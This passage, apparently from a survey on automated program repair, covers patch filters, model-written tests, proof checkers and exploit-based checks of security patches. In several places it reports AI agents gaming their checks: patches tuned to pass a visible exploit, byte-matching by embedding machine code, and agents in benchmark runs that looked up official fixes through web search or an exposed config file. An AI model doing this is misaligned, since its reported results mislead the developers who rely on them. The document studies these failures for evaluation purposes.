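When researchers added Opad to the repair tool SPR, SPR correctly fixed only one more bug. This is probably because SPR's candidate space contains no correct patch for most bugs, so rejecting a wrong patch usually leaves no correct one to find. Qi and colleagues found the same problem when they gave GenProg better tests.

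### Similarity of execution traces

PATCH-SIM, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose, compares how the program runs before and after the patch. It assumes that a correct patch changes the failing runs a lot and the passing runs very little. A trace is the sequence of statements that a run executes, and the distance between two traces is

distance = 1 − (length of longest common subsequence) / (length of longer trace)

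The method has four steps:

1. A random test generator produces new inputs that reach the patched code.
2. PATCH-SIM runs each input on the buggy program and labels it passing or failing, according to which existing test has the most similar trace. If the nearest passing and failing tests are equally close, it discards the input.
3. It runs every test on the program before and after the patch and measures the distance between the two traces.
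4. It rejects the patch if any passing test changes by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change in a passing test is at least as big as the average change in the failing tests.

In one example, a Java charting library threw an exception when drawing a chart with no data. A repair tool generated a patch that made the drawing method return immediately. The tests passed because they checked only that no exception occurred. PATCH-SIM rejected the patch because a passing test that used to run the drawing code now skipped all of it.

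PATCH-SIM could not distinguish between the three February patches. They change the traces of the three tests in the same way (counting the edited `if` line as the same statement), so it would accept them all. It would also discard the year 2000 as a new test, because in the original function 2000 has the same trace as both 2024, which passes, and 1900, which fails.

Xiong and colleagues tested PATCH-SIM on 139 patches from classical repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches and none of the 29 correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%. But with only 29 correct patches, a true rejection rate of nearly 10% could still produce no rejections. PATCH-SIM also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers, or 8.2%. Ten of those 16 left the program's behaviour on the passing tests almost unchanged but used different statements, for instance by calling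 another method that does the same thing. PATCH-SIM therefore penalizes restructuring, which human developers do more often than GenProg.

Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.05 filtered out nine more wrong patches but also four correct ones, so the stricter threshold would not have been a good tradeoff.

### Learned classifiers and lost repairs

A learned classifier learns from patches labelled by people which features separate correct patches from wrong ones. It can then classify a patch for a new bug without a human-written fix to compare it with. ODS, for example, uses features of the code's syntax.

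Syntax can mislead a patch filter. *Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) describes two Java patches that make the same edit, changing a check that a variable is not null into a check that it is. The edit correctly fixes a crash in one program but causes a crash in the other. ODS rejected both patches. PATCH-SIM also rejected the correct one, because the patch changed the traces of passing tests. Song and Oh's filter, PRISM, analyses the code before and after a patch and records changes in behaviour, such as "removes a null pointer exception" or "makes a method always return the same value". It learns a logical formula over these features that keeps a chosen share of the correct patches in its training data and rejects as many wrong ones as it can.

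They tested the filters on 589 correct and 1,348 wrong patches that ten repair tools had written for Defects4J bugs. The last column of the table is the number of times the first patch left after filtering was correct, added up across all ten tools, so one bug can count several times. The accuracy column can be calculated from the two columns after it. The last row shows a hypothetical filter that rejects every patch.

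| Filter | Accuracy | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches rejected | First patch correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 589 | 0 | 176 |
| PATCH-SIM | 32% | 392 | 223 | 127 |
| ODS | 64% | 160 | 1,071 | 58 |
| Hand-written rules | 62% | 555 | 641 | 174 |
| PRISM | 47% | 582 | 329 | 185 |
| Reject everything | 70% | 0 | 1,348 | 0 |

ODS classified far more patches correctly than PRISM, yet it cut the number of correct first choices by two thirds. Most of the patches were wrong, so a filter could score well by rejecting nearly all of them. Rejecting a wrong patch helps only if that patch is ranked ahead of a correct one. This was true in 37 cases, so a filter could add at most 37 correct first choices, but a bad one could lose all 176 that were already correct. Many bugs have only one correct patch among the candidates, and a filter that rejects it leaves the bug unfixed.

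ODS and PRISM differ in how many correct patches they keep, which precision doesn't show either. After filtering, about 37% of the remaining patches were correct with ODS and 36% with PRISM. By the odds formula from an earlier section, passing either filter is about equally good evidence that a patch is correct.

PATCH-SIM did much worse here than in its original evaluation. It rejected 33% of the correct patches but only 17% of the wrong ones, so passing the filter was slight evidence that a patch was wrong. Wu and colleagues cite another reassessment, in which PATCH-SIM rejected 3 of 10 correct patches and 210 of 493 wrong ones. A filter's error rates, like a test suite's, depend on which tools wrote the patches.

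PRISM's 185 may make it look somewhat better than it is, because Song and Oh chose its strictness by experiment, picking the setting that rejected the most wrong patches without lowering the number of bugs fixed. The hand-written rules are also more attractive than the last column suggests. Without a filter, a developer reading the patches in order would have read 609 in total to reach the first correct patch in every case that had one. PRISM reduced the total to 537 and the rules reduced it to 286, though part of the rules' reduction came from 13 cases in which they rejected every correct patch.

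Reordering patches is less drastic than rejecting them. *Ranking Plausible Patches by Historic Feature Frequencies* (2024) describes Prevarank, which moves a patch up the list if it resembles past fixes. It moved 29% of the correct patches into the top three and 2% out. This helps a developer who reads several patches, but a loop that submits only the first can still miss a correct patch if reordering moves it out of first place. In Song and Oh's experiment, another reordering method, Shibboleth, lowered the number of correct first choices from 176 to 152.

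Rejecting a correct patch also matters less if the proposer can write another. In one case PRISM rejected a correct patch because it left an unused variable behind, but the repair tool had also produced a correct patch without one. A language model can keep sampling patches after a tool with a short list of templates would have run out. This fits Iyengar's result that a filter is more useful when an agent has several attempts per task.

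### Filters compared with a random choice

In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters save developers any work by comparing five of them with reading the patches in random order. They used 819 patches from ten classical tools that had all run for the same length of time, and 170 from RepairLLaMA, a repair system built on a language model. They had also selected a sixth filter, but it crashed on more than half of the classical patches.

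The classical tools produced at least one correct patch for 45 bugs. For 71% to 96% of these bugs, depending on the filter, a developer reading patches in random order would have a 95% chance of finding a correct one after reading no more patches than they would with the filter.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the filters. It assumes that someone using a filter reads every wrong patch the filter let through before reaching a correct one, while the random reader only has to be 95% sure of reaching one. The filters also had little reading to save, because random reading required a median of only three patches. Ties count in favour of random reading, and for 16 of the 45 bugs every patch was correct, so no filter could have helped, though for 13 of those 16 at least one filter rejected every patch.

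The Invalidator filter, which runs the program, kept nearly all the correct patches but also most of the wrong ones. The LLM4PatchCorrect filter, which uses a language model, rejected most of the wrong patches but also most of the correct ones.

| | Invalidator | LLM4PatchCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches kept, classical tools | 92% | 45% |
| Wrong patches rejected, classical tools | 35% | 87% |
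| Correct patches kept, RepairLLaMA | 89% | 37% |
| Wrong patches rejected, RepairLLaMA | 12% | 77% |
| Seconds per patch, classical tools | 186 | 8 |

Both filters did worse on patches written by a language model. Invalidator kept 89% of the correct ones and 88% of the wrong ones, so passing it was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of filter, but they did not test this.

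### Tests that a model writes from the issue

The issue for an open bug is often the best available statement of what the program should do, and a language model can turn it into a reproduction test. SWT-Bench, a benchmark for such tests, includes an experiment that used them to filter patches. According to Wu and colleagues, 47.8% of the patches the filter accepted were correct by the benchmark's standard, but it accepted only 20% of all the correct ones. For every 100 correct patches, the filter accepted 20, along with about 22 wrong ones.

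Before a fix exists, a team can check only that a new test fails on the buggy code. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for SWE-bench Verified in which one agent writes a test from the issue, and the harness accepts the test only if it fails on the buggy code. A second agent then revises its patch against that test but cannot edit the test. In one Django task, the first patch checked a setting's type only if the setting was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. The test failed, and the agent corrected the condition.

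The effect of the tests depended on which model wrote them. The repair agent used a Qwen model and resolved 61.2% of the tasks without the tests. Tests from the same Qwen model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's tests both failed on the buggy code and passed on the human fix. Training raised that share to 62.2%. When the repair agent was also trained, the system resolved 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for the trained agent without tests.

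A test that passes on the human fix can still misjudge other patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many different agents. Each task had on average about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly.

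| Model writing the tests | Failed on the buggy code, passed on the human fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every patch judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The last column is a strict standard, since one mistake in about 130 patches is enough to fail a task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in the last column is not statistically significant. The middle columns are more useful for judging how the tests would work as a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but also half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected nearly as many wrong patches and kept two thirds of the correct ones, so they would probably make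 the better filter.

One task concerned the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a default setting listed several network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted some patches labelled wrong. It also rejected some patches labelled correct because it required an error when the list was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests do. The issue does not mention the order of the addresses, so the official tests are not obviously a better guide to it. Lu and colleagues took all their labels from official tests, after removing tasks whose tests looked weak or too specific.

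Even so, these tests rejected far more wrong patches than the agents' own checks did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Those agents could revise both the patch and the check until the patch passed, whereas the patches Lu and colleagues collected had not been revised against the new tests. The two sets of patches also differ in other ways, but the result fits the risk from feedback described in the third premise.

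### Strengthening a test suite with mutants

A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault, and a test suite that fails to notice the fault has a gap. SWE-ABS, which Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied to SWE-bench Verified, uses mutants of the human fix to find and close such gaps:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the human fix and the developers' tests.
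2. The model loosens any test that depends on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program analysis finds code that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and the model adds tests for the parts that no test reaches.
4. The model writes mutants of the human fix that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each one is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the fix.
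5. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If one that behaves the same fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

In one Django task, the patch had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The human fix converts the password to a string. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A new test with a non-string password rejects them.

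SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

Some of the new tests were too strict. Before the main evaluation, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests. Because the 53 are tasks rather than patches, we can't tell from this count how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistaken. The method has two steps for loosening overly strict tests, but it still needed people to review them. A project that strengthened its tests this way without a review would probably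 reject some valid fixes.

### Checks measured against every possible repair

A project can't use SWE-ABS on an open bug because there is no human fix to mutate. The old program is always available, but its behavior is wrong where the bug occurs. UnsatGuided, a classical method, generated extra tests to guide the repair tool Nopol. Wu and colleagues report that these tests reduced newly introduced faults in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but improved incomplete fixes in two cases and made them worse in two.

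The old program is a much better guide when the task is to preserve its behaviour. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies code that has to keep working after the language or library it depends on changes. After one such change, a Python function that adds numbers returns a slightly more accurate total, which no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger. Nothing crashes, so a careless check misses the difference.

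The study's 73 tasks came from documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiment, a repair was a choice among a fixed set of code fragments, so each check could be run on every possible repair, not only on those a model proposed. A repair counted as wrong if it failed the hidden tests.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
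| Typical inputs and one edge case that the researchers wrote from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and up to three that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from the release note | 7.0% |
| The same, keeping only inputs for which the model said the old output was still right | 15.7% |

The edge case left false rejections at 1.0%. In the odds formula, this one extra input raised the factor for a pass from about 2.4 to about 15. This is the best support in this section for the fifth premise, since the release note pointed to the input and the old program supplied the answer. The last row shows that the method is fragile when it relies on the model's judgment. The model often classified the old output as no longer applicable to the very inputs that exposed the change, which discarded useful tests.

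Letting each model write tests for its own repairs helped less, and none of those gains was statistically significant. In an exploratory comparison, tests from the strongest model worked best, and models' tests of their own repairs did no worse than tests from other models. Together with the ExecCritic results, this suggests that the test writer's capability matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the repair.

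Error rates were higher for some kinds of mistake. When Chen and colleagues added 233 wrong repairs that match the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of them passed the check with the researchers' edge case. They then had models write whole programs and tested the wrong ones that ran cleanly on the typical input. Adding the edge case cut the share of these programs accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's figures are uncertain because it wrote few wrong programs, but they match Iyengar's data, in which stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch.

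## Proofs, reference programs and other strong oracles

Every check in the previous section let some wrong patches through. A few oracles almost never do, such as exact comparisons with a working program and programs that check mathematical proofs. With an oracle like this, a loop can produce correct results that are far too long for anyone to read. "Correct" here means that the result meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, which can itself be wrong.

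### Proof checkers

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. For software, the statement to prove might be "for every year, this function returns the number of days in February". The proposer writes both the code and the proof, and the checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input in the statement.

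Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. With such a checker, f (the chance that a wrong candidate passes) is zero in the precision formula from an earlier section, so every candidate that passes is correct. For the harder bug in that section, 100 draws would return a correct patch 85% of the time, up from 16% with ordinary tests, and no patch the rest of the time.

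False rejections then only make the search take longer. If the model could prove one in ten of its correct patches, the loop would need about 1,000 draws to do as well. A pass after many failures is also as trustworthy as a pass on the first attempt, which isn't true of ordinary tests.

This does not conflict with the finding that no perfect general-purpose checker can exist, because a proof checker only checks whether the supplied proof is valid. It rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is correct.

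### Repair by constraint solving

Some classical tools used logic to search for patches as well as to check them. SemFix, from 2013, works on one suspicious expression at a time:

1. It replaces the expression with an unknown.
2. It runs the tests symbolically, which means it tracks formulas instead of particular values, and works out what the unknown must equal for each test to pass.
3. It gives these requirements to a constraint solver, which builds an expression that meets them from a list of allowed parts, such as variables, constants and comparisons.

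Angelix, from 2016, extends this to several expressions at once. In the February function, the `if` condition must be false for 2023, true for 2024 and false for 1900. The solver doesn't have to try candidates one by one, and it can also establish when no combination of the allowed parts meets these requirements.

But the requirements still come from the tests, so constraint solving makes the search more efficient without making the oracle any stronger. A solver looking for the smallest change to `year % 4 == 0` could replace the 4 with an 8. Of the three tested years, only 2024 is divisible by 8, so the patch passes, but the function then misses every second leap year.

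### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis combines this kind of search with a stronger check. A solver proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a checker looks for an input on which the program is wrong. If the checker finds one, that input becomes a new example and the solver tries again. The loop stops when the checker proves that no such input exists.

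Suppose the solver has to fill in three whole numbers between 1 and 500 in this condition:

```
year % A == 0 and (year % B != 0 or year % C == 0)
```

There are 125 million combinations. The checker compares each proposal with Python's own calendar library for every year from 1583, the first full year of the Gregorian calendar, to 9999. One round goes like this:

1. The solver starts from the three original tests and proposes A = 8 and C = 1. Every year is divisible by 1, so the part in brackets is always true, and this is the eight-year rule again.
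2. The checker finds that the first wrong year is 1588, which was a leap year but is not divisible by 8.
3. The loop adds 1588 to the examples. A must now divide both 2024 and 1588. The original tests allowed 13 values of A, and only 1, 2 and 4 meet the new requirement.

In the next round, the solver might propose 4, 100 and 500, which is wrong for 1600. The loop ends when a proposal is right in all 8,417 years. That proposal could be the usual 4, 100 and 400, or 4, 100 and 16, which gives the same answers because a multiple of 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400.

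The solver receives every input it got wrong, the kind of feedback that produced the 1900-only patch. Here that feedback can't lead to a false acceptance, because the final check covers every relevant input. A proposer that added an exception for each counterexample would need 63 exceptions, and the resulting program would be ugly but correct through the year 9999. Most programs have too many inputs to check one at a time, so the checker has to use a solver or a proof to cover them all together.

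### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest success of proposing against a sound checker comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

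Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. The certification rests on four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
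4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Most of this work guards against a proposer exploiting the oracle. Lean code can run commands while it compiles, so the communities exported the proof as inert data and ran the checkers on that. GenProg's harness lacked this separation when it ran PHP's tests on the patched PHP interpreter. A proof could also assume its conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

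Several checkers are better than one because any checker can have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a proof of something false. Two of the checkers used here come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't do this. For a false result to pass, every checker would also have had to make the same mistake, which is much less likely for separately written programs than for two language models reviewing the same patch.

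### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs about software used to take too long for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found.

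The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted these tests into statements that no input can cause a failure. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and in doing so found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

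EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply to 239 test programs, not to every function in the libraries, and only to inputs under 64 MB. They also assume that the program runs in a single thread and that the project's formal models of Linux and RISC-V, a family of processor designs, are accurate. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete x86 program. Both projects work on compiled code, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs.

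The most important limit of the proofs is that they don't show that a program's output is right. They show only that it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. All three February patches could pass such a check, as they could pass Opad's, and so could GenProg's patch that disabled POST requests in nullhttpd. A no-crash proof is therefore strong evidence that a patch has removed a memory error, but only the library's other tests can show that the library still works correctly.

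### Rebuilding a program from its binary

A reference program can also supply the right answers. In decompilation, programmers try to recover source code from a compiled program. Hobbyists do this with old video games, and many aim for a "matching" result, which means that the new code, built with the original compiler and settings, produces a file identical to the original in every byte.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) attributes much of AI's recent success in this field to that check, which an agent can run repeatedly for hours without a person grading the work. Projects for GoldenEye 007 and Halo recently passed major milestones, and one developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable 2009 Call of Duty game from its compiled file. Many of these projects build on five or six years of work by volunteers, so AI doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, Koebler's *Video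 Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that one community closed because AI had made the work too easy.

A byte-for-byte match proves that the new code behaves like the old program when built in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that the source is any good. Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, as wanting code that a developer of that era could plausibly have written. A file that embedded the original machine code would match every byte but be useless to a reader. An agent that submitted such a file would be exploiting the oracle, even though the byte comparison is always correct.

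A reference program is less useful for repairing code than for porting it or speeding it up, because in repair the reference contains the bug and can show only what should stay the same.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. The table shows what happens if a checker compares four versions of the February function with four possible specifications.

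| Specification | Original | Full rule | Century rule | 1900 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is 28 or 29 | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| The result is 28 if the year is not divisible by 4 | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| The result is 29 exactly when the year is divisible by 4 | Proved | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| The result follows the Gregorian rule | Rejected | Proved | Rejected | Rejected |

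The first specification is nearly trivial and the second is incomplete, so neither distinguishes the versions. The third repeats the original author's mistake, so the checker accepts the bug and rejects the right fix. This could easily happen if one model writes both the code and the specification, because a misreading of the issue would appear in both.

Mathematicians have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the real one. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that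 Lean had accepted the proof could have assumed so.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in software. They reproduced a published system in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must satisfy. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answers. The cause was the prompt, whose example had no postcondition either.

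The researchers' own system rejects programs like these. Separate agents running on the same model write the specification, the code and the proof, and the postcondition has to refer to the specification. Of the Rust programs this system verified, 11.5% still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Errors in the hidden tests could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications probably explain many. For example, the specification for a function that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative, and a function that always returns 0 would satisfy it.

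These rates come from short exercises and an older model, so they don't predict how often today's models would misstate what a large program should do. But they show that f can be well above zero if "wrong" means "not what the user wanted", even when the checker makes no mistakes. On the second benchmark, the stricter system succeeded from start to finish in only 535 of 6,870 attempts (7.8%), so the first premise becomes harder to meet when a candidate needs a proof as well as correct code.

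A specification can also leave out valid inputs. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of such tasks, describes one in which a number k may be as large as the number of distinct values in a list. The model's specification required k to be smaller than that, so a program that failed whenever the two were equal could still be proved to meet the specification.

Finally, the proof may be about a different version of the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated Anthropic's Agent SDK into Lean and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find more. But they don't think such a run can show whether the code is correct, because a proof about the translation applies to the original code only if the two behave alike.

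### Which bugs have a usable specification

How much a strong oracle can help therefore depends on the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Source of the specification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a crash or memory error | A rule that applies to any program | Whether the program still does its job |
| Following a published format or protocol | The standard | Choices that the standard leaves to developers |
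| Porting or speeding up working code | The old program | Bugs in the old program, and readability |
| Sorting, searching or compressing data | A short mathematical property | Speed and memory use |
| Changing what a feature does | The issue, and whatever its users expect | Often most of the intended behaviour |

The second row describes a much stronger result than a no-crash proof. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format. People wrote that standard for other purposes, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the kernel's code.

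Short properties can be effective if they are complete. GenProg's empty list met the requirement that the output be in order, but it would have failed a requirement that the output also contain the same items as the input. For compression, the property is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The GenProg-era patch that left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files would have failed this check immediately.

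Many everyday bugs fall in the last row. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Even after a bug is found, someone still has to write down the implicit rule before a checker can use it.

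A proof checker can't settle whether a patch is correct if no one has decided what the code should do. This was true of most of the patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge. In their Matplotlib example, someone would first have had to decide how a reloaded figure should behave. After that, a single ordinary test might have been enough.

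## Security patches checked against an exploit

Security bugs seem to avoid the problem of deciding what the code should do, because everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash or let an attacker take control. Reports of security flaws often include an exploit or proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Running the patched program on that input is an easy test, and many tools and benchmarks use little beyond this single reproduction test as their oracle.

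### Stopping the exploit, removing the cause, keeping the behaviour

A good security patch stops the known exploit. It also removes the root cause, so that other inputs can't exploit the same mistake, and it lets legitimate inputs work as before.

This C function copies a name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length:

```
void store_name(const char *input, size_t length) {
    char name[64];
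    memcpy(name, input, length);
    ...
}
```

Valid names can be up to 64 bytes long. Suppose the exploit sends the letter A 200 times. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take over the program. Adding any one of the following lines before the copy stops the exploit.

| Added line | Stops the exploit | Removes the root cause | Preserves behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
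| `if (input[0] == 'A') return;` | Yes | No | No |
| `if (length == 200) return;` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `if (length > 32) return;` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `if (length > 64) return;` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The guard against the letter A achieves only the first aim. An attacker can send 200 Bs instead, and the program no longer stores the name Anna. A regression test with such a name would catch the second problem. Like the 1900-only patch, the check for exactly 200 bytes handles only one case, so catching it takes another exploit, such as one with 201 bytes.

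A fuzzer can search for further exploits automatically, as Opad did. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would accept the 32-byte limit. Rejecting that patch requires knowing that longer names are valid.

### ClearView and normal behaviour

ClearView, a research system from 2009, got some of that knowledge from the program's normal runs. It recorded invariants, conditions that held every time the program reached a certain point. For the function above, one might be that the length never exceeds 64. When a monitor detected an attack, ClearView looked for invariants the attack had violated. It then generated patches that each restored one of them by changing a value or the program's path. It monitored the patched program to see which patch worked best.

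ClearView patched nine of ten defects after trying at most three candidates for each, while GenProg and SPR often tried thousands. The invariants limited ClearView's candidates to a small set based on normal behaviour, so few would be patches like the check for exactly 200 bytes.

This approach depends on how varied the normal runs are. If users had only entered names of up to 32 bytes, ClearView could learn 32 as the limit and reject valid longer names. A patch counted as successful if the program survived the attack and kept working, which is a weaker standard than correctness.

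### Patches that stop only the crash

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much a single exploit misses. Their work is the research behind a Help Net Security report, Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, and checked each AI-written patch in four steps:

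1. The project has to build.
2. The exploit has to run ten times without causing the crash, because some bugs appear only occasionally.
3. The project's existing tests have to pass.
4. The tests that the developers added with their own fix have to pass.

A bug in PHP shows why the last step matters. The function `range()` lists the values between two endpoints, but the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the interpreter, which had wrongly classified the inputs as strings. The developers fixed that classification check. A more defensive patch raises an error unless both inputs are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects mixed inputs such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test includes that call.

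Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. The last column gives the share of wrong patches that still stopped the crash, counting a patch as wrong if it failed the developers' tests.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Stopped the crash but failed those tests | Wrong patches that stopped the crash |
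|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 38 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 41 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33 | 75% |

The last column is f, the chance that a wrong patch passes the check. Knowing that an Opus 4.7 patch stops the crash multiplies the odds that it is correct by only about 1.3. Better models wrote more correct patches, but the exploit caught a smaller share of their mistakes, as Iyengar also found with programming exercises. The existing tests added little, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

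The exploit was an even weaker check when the agent could see it. For the 62 Go bugs, the exploits were short, readable programs. Without seeing them, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 43 crashes, and 26 of its patches passed the developers' tests. When it could read them, it stopped 59 crashes, but only 30 of its patches passed. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests rose from about 40% to 49%, and f rose from about 47% to 91%. This is direct evidence against the third premise, that a pass remains good evidence after feedback, although it comes from only one run in each condition. The agent still produced more good patches when it could see the exploit.

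The form of the exploit also mattered. Most exploits for the C and C++ bugs were files of raw data, and giving the agent access to them changed neither figure. The bug reports already included a trace of the crash, so the agent may have learned little more from the files. Telling the agent how to build and test these projects raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

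Some of the developers' tests may be so narrow that they reject correct patches. Le and colleagues also found errors in the evaluation. One agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but that test prevented the harness from adding the developers' test to the same file, so the harness recorded a failure. Such collisions could affect up to 32% of the bugs in a run, so the researchers changed their harness to restore those test files before adding the developers' versions. In other runs, agents found the official fix through a web search, the project's history or a badly protected configuration file.

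### The 1Password study

The best-known recent study of AI security patches is *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026). It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The researchers, who work on a new security team at the password-manager company 1Password, chose especially difficult bugs for this study, the team's first project.

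All six vulnerabilities were serious, and each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths. They were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. The earliest was disclosed in March 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

The agents worked in three modes: writing one patch without iteration, revising a patch with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which varied in how much information they contained and whether it was correct. They ran 20 attempts for each combination of model, vulnerability, mode and prompt, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 in which the agent appeared to have looked for the official fix.

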